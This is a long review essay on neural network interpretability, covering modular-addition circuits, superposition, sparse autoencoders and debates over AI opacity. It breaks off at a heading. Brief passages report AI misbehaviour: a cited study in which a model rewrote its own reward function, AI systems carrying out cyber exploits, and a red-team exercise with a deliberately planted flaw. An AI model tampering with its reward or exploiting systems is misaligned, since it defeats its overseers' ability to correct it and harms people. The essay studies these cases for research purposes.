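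A smaller modulus makes the network's method easier to follow. Modulo 7, the sum of 5 and 4 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. If the numbers 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, about 51.4 degrees apart, then 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees. A full turn returns to the same point, just as adding 7 leaves the remainder unchanged, so 462.9 degrees is the same position as 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 is.

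The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. If w is the angle of one step, two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The coordinates of 5 are (−0.223, −0.975) and those of 4 are (−0.901, −0.434). The first identity gives 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975. These are the coordinates of 2.

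The network must then turn this point into an answer. It gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c). The score is highest when c is correct, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and the cosine is 1. Another identity makes the score easy to compute:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

For any given c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so the network can store them in its output weights.

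One circle is enough to find the answer, but the margin is small. In the example, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.62. The network widens this margin by adding up the scores from several circles. On circle k, each number is k steps further round than the one before it, so the score is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). Numbers that are close together on one circle are therefore further apart on another.

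| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The network trained on 113 numbers uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

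Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs consist almost entirely of waves at those five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the weights. Of the 512 hidden neurons, 433 mostly followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

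Their most convincing tests involved changing the network. When they replaced the activations of those 433 neurons with values from the formula, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and accuracy stayed the same. When they kept only the parts of the neurons' activity that match cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), the loss fell by 77%, so the parts they removed seem to have been noise. When they removed the ten directions that carry these values to the output, the network did worse than random guessing. The formula fits the other 79 neurons less well, but the network evidently works without whatever the formula misses.

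Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers explain grokking. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network gradually built its circles, while its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the answers the network had memorised. Testing only the network's answers would have missed the gradual change that came first. But the researchers had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

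### Different algorithms for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, which used the method above, which they call the Clock. In the other, they held the transformer's attention constant. Attention combines information from different positions in the input, and the Clock needs it to multiply values from the two inputs, so this network had to add in another way.

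The network finds the point halfway between the two inputs. In the modulo 7 example, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is at an angle of 231.4 degrees. Doubling that gives 462.9 degrees, which is the position of 2 again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. These lines divide the circle into slices, and the researchers call the method the Pizza.

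The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. When two inputs are almost opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet, so its position barely shows which line it is on. Using several circles reduces this problem, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of the answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got all of them right with three. The weakness also helped the researchers identify the method. When they isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

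Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm at once, and others that used more complicated methods. If a small change in design can produce a new algorithm for adding two numbers, researchers cannot assume that their account of one language model will apply to another.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 5 leaves 1 when divided by 2 and leaves 2 when divided by 3, it must be 5, though each remainder alone would fit more than one number. In the same way, each neuron in these networks responds to a group of possible answers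 that are close together on its circle, and the network outputs the answer where the groups overlap. They found this pattern in networks with one to four layers. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus, so networks that handled far more numbers needed only a few more circles.

Whether this is enough to defend universality depends on how much detail an explanation needs. McCracken and colleagues describe what the networks have in common, which would help someone starting to study a new one. But the Pizza has trouble with inputs that the Clock handles well, so anyone trying to predict a network's mistakes would still have to find out which version it used.

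Two papers from 2026 are more encouraging. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* reports that a diffusion model, a kind of network that generates images, also combines waves by trigonometric identities when it learns to add numbers presented as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* examines networks that multiply. Earlier researchers had found waves at every frequency in such networks and concluded that multiplication used a less readable algorithm than addition. According to the paper, they had used a form of the Fourier transform that suits addition but not multiplication. The right form shows that the networks use only a few frequencies and multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 5 equals 3⁵ and 4 equals 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, or 27, which leaves a remainder of 6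 when divided by 7. Ordinary multiplication gives 20, which also leaves 6.

This is good evidence for the optimists' claim that a network can look inscrutable because people are studying it with the wrong tool. Cammarata makes the same complaint about much larger networks. But finding the right tool required knowing about adding exponents, and language models may use methods that no mathematician has described.

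### From addition to language models

The addition networks show that training for performance alone can produce a readable algorithm, but they are much weaker evidence about language models. The researchers chose a task with an exact solution in familiar mathematics. They could also test all 12,769 pairs, which would have let them rule out wrong answers without understanding the network, but nobody can test a language model on every possible text. Training eventually removed the answers that the addition network had memorised, whereas a language model has to keep a huge number of memorised facts. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and that larger models use more and larger circuits. They think researchers will need to automate the work.

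Researchers already use AI to describe features. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized language model. It used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. An AI system then labeled the features. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3% of them. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of six main directions for the field and propose guardrails for it.

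Amodei agrees with Yudkowsky that training does nothing to make networks understandable, but he is optimistic because of recent results, including early work on tracing the steps a language model takes to reach an answer. He also describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He compares the long-term goal to an MRI scan that would show whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to get around its safeguards. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). But he feared that extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he announced that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

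Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand the mechanisms of networks completely. By December 2026, after a year of change, it had moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of detail (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who read a model's written reasoning may miss more than they used to. Another reason is that AI systems had misbehaved in serious ways, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigators needed to find out why.

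The new priorities are closer to Amodei's 2027 goal than to his MRI scan, because a tool can detect problems without explaining a whole model. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic had four weeks left when Lindsey's update appeared, and the goal looked unlikely to be met. Lindsey describes a growing need to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, and tools that reliably detected most problems would presumably have caught more of it beforehand.

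## The argument that opaque machines are no worse than opaque people

Pessimists and optimists both treat the opacity of neural networks as a problem. A third group thinks people worry about it too much. Patients trust doctors and defendants submit to judges without seeing inside their heads, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People rely on human decision-makers whose thinking nobody can inspect.
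2. Developers can make machines at least as transparent as those people.
3. If some amount of transparency is enough for a person, it is enough for a machine doing the same job.
4. Demanding more of the machine is therefore a double standard.

Defenders of the argument mostly argue for the first two premises and often leave the third unstated, but critics' strongest objections are to the third.

### Doctors, judges and lithium

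The technology investor Vijay Pande made the popular version of this argument in the New York Times, in *Artificial Intelligence's 'Black Box' Is Nothing to Fear* (Pande, 2018). He imagines a patient asking a doctor how she reached a diagnosis. She can mention some of the evidence, but she also followed some hunches, and she cannot list every study, mentor and past patient that influenced her. Pande concludes that human intelligence has always been a black box. He thinks AI is more transparent, because people can audit it and build debugging tools for it.

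This case depends partly on tools that Pande predicted people would "inevitably" build. He also thinks a machine's diagnosis is better because it has "a direct connection to the data". The pneumonia networks had that connection too, and they probably learned from the data that asthma protects patients.

A more careful version comes from Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They support a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions and dispute only what the explanation should contain. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain behaviour: by the physics of a thing's parts, by its design, or by beliefs and desires that make the behaviour sensible. He called the last the *intentional stance*. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, her friends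 want to hear that reason, not a list of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues think machine decisions should be explained in the same way, by telling users which factors counted and how much. They think users seldom need to know about the machine's internal workings.

Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that courts are as open as they look. Judges have wide discretion, appeal courts are reluctant to overturn their findings on witnesses' credibility, and many appeals need permission. Yet in 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and law, even if those systems were less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues fear that such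 rules would keep the best tools out of the fields that have most to gain from them. But the pneumonia project gave up accuracy for transparency, and was probably right to, because a test of accuracy would have missed the network's worst errors.

Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes. A program that recommends films might need only a certificate, while parole decisions need regular independent reviews, whether a person or a machine makes them. Their main exception is that it would probably be right to hold machines to a higher standard than people if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory.

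*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper from 2026, applies the argument to science as well. Doctors prescribe lithium and give anaesthetics without a complete account of how they work, and nobody scans the brains of people in high-stakes jobs before trusting them. The paper proposes a different test, the Predictive Understanding Benchmark, which judges methods of studying a model by how well they predict what the model will do. The benchmark compares the methods in four settings of increasing difficulty, and the decisive test is whether they also work on other models.

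The benchmark uses scoring rules that reward forecasters for giving honest probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. One version adds the squares for both possible outcomes. In that version, a forecast of 80% for something that then happens scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model, a probe scored 0.501 on data unlike its training data. The paper calls this chance, which is consistent with the two-outcome version. A method that used only the model's outward behaviour scored 0.104.

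The result is a good reason not to trust a probe outside its training conditions. But a probe is one of the simplest tools for looking inside a network, so its failure on one small model doesn't show that a detailed account of a circuit would fail too. The benchmark measures only how well people can predict behaviour, and a method could predict ordinary behaviour well but miss rare, dangerous behaviour. Doctors give every patient the same lithium, for known conditions and at known doses, whereas companies replace language models every few months and customers use them for almost anything.

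Philosophers disagree about whether researchers should start from a model's behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think they should, because methods that search inside a model for beliefs and desires are too fragile. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think safety requires knowing how the trained system works as a whole.

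### Reasons that other people can check

Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that the public applies a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. But people can hold a reasonable view for a bad reason, so the experiments don't show that the higher demand on algorithms is wrong.

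Berjon replies in *Fear the Black Box* that Pande tacitly makes two false assumptions: that machines are opaque in the same way as people, and that opacity is the only thing that matters for trust. A doctor should be able to retrace her reasoning in steps that a colleague could reproduce, even though nobody expects her to report which of her neurons fired. If she is wrong, the colleague can then point to the step that failed. This matters most when the diagnosis is surprising. If it comes from a network, doctors may be unable to tell whether it is "a flash of genius or a bug".

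Berjon's point holds even if the doctor started with a hunch and thought of the argument afterwards, because her colleague can still check the argument against the patient's symptoms. People often misreport how they reached a decision, but their justification can still be sound. Language models have weakened Berjon's contrast, since they can also write out an argument for a doctor to check. But a sound argument for one diagnosis is little evidence of how the doctor or the model will handle the next patient.

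Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the reasons people give may also affect what they do next. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant because he lacked experience. If she then hires someone with no experience, her colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has a motive to act on the reason she gave. A stated reason can have this effect even when it was false. In one set of experiments, researchers showed participants two photographs of faces, asked them to choose one, and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants defended a choice they had not made, and when they chose again later, they kept picking the face they had defended. Philosophers call this effect *mindshaping*.

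Peters contrasts this with a network that has a second program to explain its decisions. One such program, LIME, changes the inputs slightly, records how the outputs change, and fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around that one case. The formula has no effect on the network. Peters imagines a network that relies on ethnicity to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, while the second program gives age as the reason because the two are correlated in the records. Forecasts based on this explanation would often be right, but the explanation would stay wrong until a person noticed. He also worries that people will trust such explanations too much, because they expect anyone who gives a reason to stick to it.

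Mindshaping makes people more predictable but not fairer. A recruiter may stick to a bad reason, and sticking to it later doesn't make it a true explanation of why she rejected an earlier applicant. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he knew of no study comparing how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions. His contrast between people and machines is also weaker for a language model, which works from the text of the conversation so far, so a reason it has given can influence its later answers, though normally only in that conversation.

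### As transparent as feasible

In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2021), Günther and Kasirzadeh start from the principle, which Zerilli and colleagues largely share, that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can inspect and alter a network in ways that nobody can inspect or alter a judge, so under this principle the network should be more transparent. This is one standard applied to two cases in which different things are possible, though Günther and Kasirzadeh call it a double standard. They add that people are more responsible for what a network does than for what another person does, because people choose the network's design and can change it.

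Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed, killing 189 people. From the intentional stance, the plane's stability software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. An engineer could not have worked out what to fix from this, but could from an explanation of the design: the software relied heavily on one sensor, which failed.

The crash shows that people sometimes need more than reasons, but engineers could explain this design because people had written it. A trained network is harder to explain. Günther and Kasirzadeh describe an image classifier that recognises dogs using a feature such as x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³, where each x is the colour of a pixel. No belief about dogs corresponds to that formula, so they think people must explain the network's design instead. But the formula is the design, and it doesn't explain why the picture contains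 a dog. If a network works like this, neither kind of explanation will help much. That is a reason to be careful with the network, but it also means that the extra transparency Günther and Kasirzadeh want may not be feasible.

### Familiar and unfamiliar failures

The most damaging reply, Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, disputes only the third premise. He thinks the important difference is in what the hidden processes might do. In people, they are stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. A judge may be prejudiced, but she won't pursue a badly chosen goal until she has turned the universe into paper clips, a standard example of what a powerful AI might do. AI systems differ widely in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. A network could also discriminate in a new way that nobody thinks to look for.

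Hill says that if new kinds of human appeared as quickly as new AI systems do, and might be as indifferent to other people's concerns, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either. His distrust of AI systems is therefore not a prejudice against machines.

It is generous to call human beings "safe", since some have committed terrible crimes and openly explained why. A network can also be more consistent than a person, because its weights can stay fixed and its owner can test the exact copy it will use. But Hill is right that people know much more about how humans go wrong. Zerilli and colleagues should accept much of Hill's argument, because they want the standard to rise with the stakes, and the stakes may be very high if nobody knows the worst a system could do. Hill's argument has little force for a program that can only recommend films.

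### What else trust between people rests on

People have grounds for trusting one another that don't depend on seeing inside each other's heads. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the statistician Simon Myers note that other people have minds, bodies and experiences similar to ours, so we can reasonably guess that their goals and beliefs resemble our own. AI systems mostly lack this similarity. A language model has learned from human writing and can sound like a person, but that is weak evidence that it reaches its answers the way a person would.

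Another reason to trust people is that they have something to lose. *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites experiments in which participants spent money to punish others who cheated the group, though they gained nothing by it. Cooperation lasted while punishment was possible and collapsed without it. People also remember betrayals longer than ordinary honesty, so a liar is distrusted for a long time. The essay's hypothesis is that this system of detection and punishment makes trust possible, and that AI is outside the system because it cannot suffer guilt, disgrace or exclusion.

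Zerilli and colleagues had already considered this kind of objection. They replied that people need penalties because their motives can lead them astray, whereas machines "cannot be incentivised to behave poorly". This is plausible for a program that only calculates risks, but wrong about some newer systems. The essay cites a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained a model in a setting that rewarded mild cheating. The model, which had no fear of disgrace to restrain it, went on to rewrite its own reward function, the program that scored its behaviour.

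Courts and regulators can still hold the people behind an AI system accountable. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) argues that developers are responsible even for opaque systems, because they choose the training data, test and monitor the systems, and can retrain them when something looks wrong. He was answering the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, who thinks scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the workings of opaque tools. Peters replies that if trust required full transparency, nobody could trust scientists either. Penalties give a company a reason to test its model, but they do not deter the model itself.

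AI systems are easiest to compare with people in how they can be questioned. Chater and Myers point out that we test each other's explanations by asking what would have changed an answer, or why today's answer contradicts yesterday's. They want users to question AI systems in the same way. In some respects an AI is easier to test than a person, because a tester can ask it the same question thousands of times with one detail changed and wipe its memory in between. But Chater and Myers warn that a system could pass every such check and still be deceiving its questioners.

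People also learn to expect questions. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes human understanding as partly a product of having to answer to others, since people display, challenge and teach it. It predicts that a system under pressure only to predict accurately will become competent without becoming easy to understand. Institutions add more questioning. In a footnote, Peters describes an objection by Maclure, who thinks legal norms and social checks can make up for the limits of individual minds. Zerilli and colleagues answer that groups can be easy to satisfy. In a well-known study, people were more willing to let someone jump a photocopier queue if she gave a reason, even an empty one such as "because I have to make copies".

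### A refused loan

Suppose a bank officer refuses a man a loan, saying that his income is too low and that he has changed jobs twice in a year. Her manager can compare these reasons with the bank's rules, ask why the job changes matter if the second job paid more, and overrule her. But neither of them can easily find out whether his appearance also influenced her. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a well-groomed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. The officer may not be aware of such an influence, and the bank cannot test for it by sending the same man back clean-shaven to an officer who doesn't remember him.

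Now suppose a network makes the decision. It gives him a score of 46, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. Zerilli and colleagues list four kinds of explanation that a bank could offer: how much each factor counted, how often people with similar characteristics succeeded, a similar past case, or what would have changed the result. To find the last of these, the bank can change one fact and run the network again. If an income of £31,000 raises the score to 50, the bank can tell him so, and that explanation will be true even if nobody understands any of the network's weights. If a different postcode raises the score to 55, the bank should find out whether the network is using postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity.

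Such tests find only what someone thinks to try. Two facts may make no difference separately but change the decision together. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a computer could try all 1,048,576 possible applications. With 46 facts, as in the pneumonia records, there would be about 70 trillion, even if every fact had only two possible values. The bank can also hide the factors that supposedly matter and see whether the network gets less accurate, or check whether several explanation programs agree. Peters recommends combining such methods because none is foolproof.

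| What the applicant might ask | The officer | The network |
|---|---|---|
| What counted against me? | Gives reasons, but may leave out things she didn't notice | Tests can measure the effect of each fact they change |
| What would have changed the decision? | Gives her opinion | Gives an exact answer for each change someone tries |
| Would you have treated someone else the same way? | The bank can compare past files, but no two applicants are identical | The bank can change the personal details and run it again |
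| Why *should* that fact count? | Can defend her reason and be persuaded that it is a bad one | Often has no answer beyond a pattern in past loans |
| Who is responsible for a mistake? | The officer and the bank | The bank and the developer |

How much the applicant learns depends on what the bank has to tell him. According to Zerilli and colleagues, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. A non-binding note to the regulation also mentions a right to an explanation. The bank may have reasons to withhold some details. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* discusses the common objections that full disclosure could expose other people's data, help applicants game the system, and take away companies' competitive edge.

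For a decision like this one, the second premise is nearly true. The bank can learn more from the network than from the officer about what affected the result, though she is better at defending it. But the loan is an easy case, because the network works from a fixed list of facts and can only produce a score. If the bank replaced it with a language model that interviewed applicants, read their documents and sent emails on the bank's behalf, the input could be any text, and no set of tests could cover it. The bank also has very little experience of what such a model might do, compared with its long experience of what a bad loan officer might do.

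## Whether single neurons have readable meanings

Pessimists and optimists about interpretability disagree partly over what a single neuron means. If people can put the meaning of most neurons into words, researchers can start reading a large network directly; otherwise, they must first find another unit to read. For several years most of the field assumed that researchers needed another unit, and one neuron in InceptionV1 was a major reason.

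The neuron in *Zoom In* that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. But one example doesn't show how common such neurons are, and a language model has far too many neurons for people to check by hand.

### Explaining 307,200 neurons automatically

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read short passages together with a neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote an explanation such as "words to do with boats". Using only this explanation, it then estimated how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score was essentially the correlation between these estimates and the real activations. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together,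 and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds with a strength of 8 to "boat" and "cake", and not at all to "lamp" or "and". Given the explanation "boats", GPT-4 might estimate 10 for "boat" and 0 for the other three words, which gives a correlation of 0.58. Given "boats and cakes", it would estimate 10, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 1. The test therefore measures how well a description predicts a neuron's responses, and a description that lists two unrelated things can score as well as a description of one.

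Only about 1.7% of the neurons scored above 0.7, the level at which an explanation accounts for roughly half of the variation in a neuron's activity. These scores come from the more generous version of the test, which included passages that activated the neuron strongly as well as random ones. A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple meaning, but it can also mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation or made bad estimates from a good one. The test could not distinguish between these causes, so it does not really support the belief that models put unrelated ideas into the same neuron, although IBTimes UK describes the result as strengthening that belief.

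### Five features in two dimensions

The belief also had a theory behind it. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues (2022), describes a tiny network that has to squeeze a list of features into a smaller number of hidden units and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and the column gives the direction that stands for that feature in the hidden layer. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side. Multiplying by it compares the hidden activations, h, with each feature's direction in turn. The constants in b shift the results, and max(0, …) works as in the small networks above. Training reduces the loss, which is the average over many inputs of

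L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is a number for how important feature i is.

With five equally important features and two hidden units, the network could represent two features with one unit each and drop the other three. If the features are rare enough, training instead arranges the five feature directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon.

When only the first feature is on, the network compares its direction with all five. If every direction has a length of 1, each comparison gives the cosine of the angle between the two directions: 1 for the first feature itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the two features further round. All but the first should be zero. Replacing negative numbers with zero removes the −0.81s, but the neighbours still show 0.31 even though their features are off, which researchers call *interference*.

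The constants can remove it. Suppose, for simplicity, that a feature is either fully on or fully off (Elhage and colleagues allowed any value from 0 to 1). Suppose also that the directions are slightly longer, so that every comparison grows by a factor of 1.447, and that each constant in b is −0.447. The first feature then comes out as 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and its neighbours as 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The network has stored five features in two hidden units and recovers any one of them perfectly.

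Errors appear when two features are on together. If they are neighbours, both come out as 1.447 instead of 1. If they are not neighbours, they nearly cancel, so both come out as zero, and the feature between them comes out as 0.447 even though it is off. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example, in which a network shown a dog and a heart at once may misidentify them as an apple. The table compares the average squared error of the pentagon with that of a network that stores two features properly and always outputs zero for the rest.

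| Features on at once | Five features share two units | Two features have a unit each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Three | 1.95 | 1.8 |

Sharing is much better when one feature is on and slightly worse when several are, so it helps only if features seldom appear together. If each feature is on in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, the average error is about 0.11 with sharing and 0.30 without. If each is on half the time, both errors are about 1.5, and the network that doesn't share can halve its error by outputting 0.5 instead of zero for the features it dropped. Most things that a language model might represent appear in far fewer than 10% of inputs. For example, few sentences mention the Titanic, and even fewer mention both the Titanic and insulin.

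A researcher who looked only at the first hidden unit of the pentagon would see it respond positively to three of the five features and would call it polysemantic. The theory explains the cat-and-car neuron in the same way. It also explains why examining such a neuron more closely wouldn't help: which features share a unit is almost arbitrary.

The toy model shows that a network can do this, and when doing so would help it. But Elhage and colleagues used invented features that had nothing in common except being rare. Real features are often related, as cars are to trucks, and a network with too few neurons might put related features together instead.

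### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to recover the directions before they can read anything. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and used a sparse autoencoder instead. If a is the list of activations to be rewritten and â is the rewritten version, the autoencoder computes:

f = max(0, Wₑa + bₑ)

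â = W_d f + b_d

Each number in f is the strength of one feature, and the columns of W_d are the features' directions. Training reduces

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rewritten activations, and the second is the sum of the strengths of all the features used. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. In the pentagon, for instance, the autoencoder could reproduce the first feature's direction exactly by using that feature with a strength of 1, or by mixing its two neighbours with a strength of 1.62 each. Both options have no error, but the strengths add up to 1 for the single feature and 3.24 for the mixture, so training favours the single feature.

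The researchers applied this to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and got more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The neurons were less readable than the features. A rater scored them for readability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things, and even wrote that it was the bridge. This is much better evidence than a list of matching passages, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. The method also works on image networks. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that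 detect curves, but the family has gaps at some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports autoencoder features that fill these gaps. It also reports polysemantic neurons that the autoencoder split into cleaner parts.

Sparse autoencoders also produce readable-looking features from untrained networks. When researchers trained them on language models with random weights, the features got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. One possible reason is that the structure is already in the text. The word "bridge" enters a model as its own list of numbers, and multiplying that list by random weights mostly keeps it distinct from other words, so an autoencoder can find a "bridge" feature in a network that has learned nothing about bridges. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learning, such as one that recognises the Golden Gate both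 in a photograph and in Greek text, which a random network would not be expected to have. But the usual average scores don't separate the two kinds, so a high score for thousands of features is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

### The claim that networks are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata, an early supporter of the superposition theory, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his co-authors had misread the evidence for it, and that most neurons in modern networks are readable without any autoencoder. His employer, Goodfire, which IBTimes UK reports was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, sells interpretability, so it has an obvious interest in people believing that networks are readable. But Cammarata is contradicting two of his own best-known papers, which researchers seldom do lightly.

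Cammarata starts with the cat-and-car neuron. He had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times, but had never spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common. When he did, he decided that the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the nose of a bullet train and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata thinks InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons like this, each detecting a pose or shape across many kinds of object.

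The V shape is a better explanation than a list because it covers things that were never on the list, like the bullet train. However, cat legs, which *Zoom In* also listed, aren't obviously V-shaped. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. So "V shape" may not be enough to predict how strongly the neuron responds to a cat and to a folded napkin.

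Shared properties are also easy to find in hindsight. Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and cigarette-wrapping machines, all of which Italy produces. The example shows how a seemingly random list can have a simple explanation. But a clever person could probably find something in common between almost any five things, so the explanation also needs to predict what else the neuron responds to.

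Cammarata calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones, which then branch into more. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things, but watching it develop would show how each meaning led to the next.

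Recursive generalization and superposition are nearly opposite explanations of why one neuron covers several things. Under recursive generalization, the things share a neuron because they are similar, while under superposition they share it because they rarely appear together. Which explanation is right matters to anyone trying to interpret a neuron, because if its meanings are related, finding one is a clue to the rest.

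Cammarata's main experimental evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. He then trained a version with the same size and training data but with newer design changes that help deep layers learn, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He concludes that the original layer was hard to interpret because it had learned badly. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should have had the most jumbled neurons. Instead, they had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars, where larger networks had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

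He also withdraws the example that introduced superposition, an InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. In 2019, he and Olah thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to read. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example. This is a serious gap in the case for superposition, though he has little evidence of how hard people have looked.

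### Poles, and three percentages

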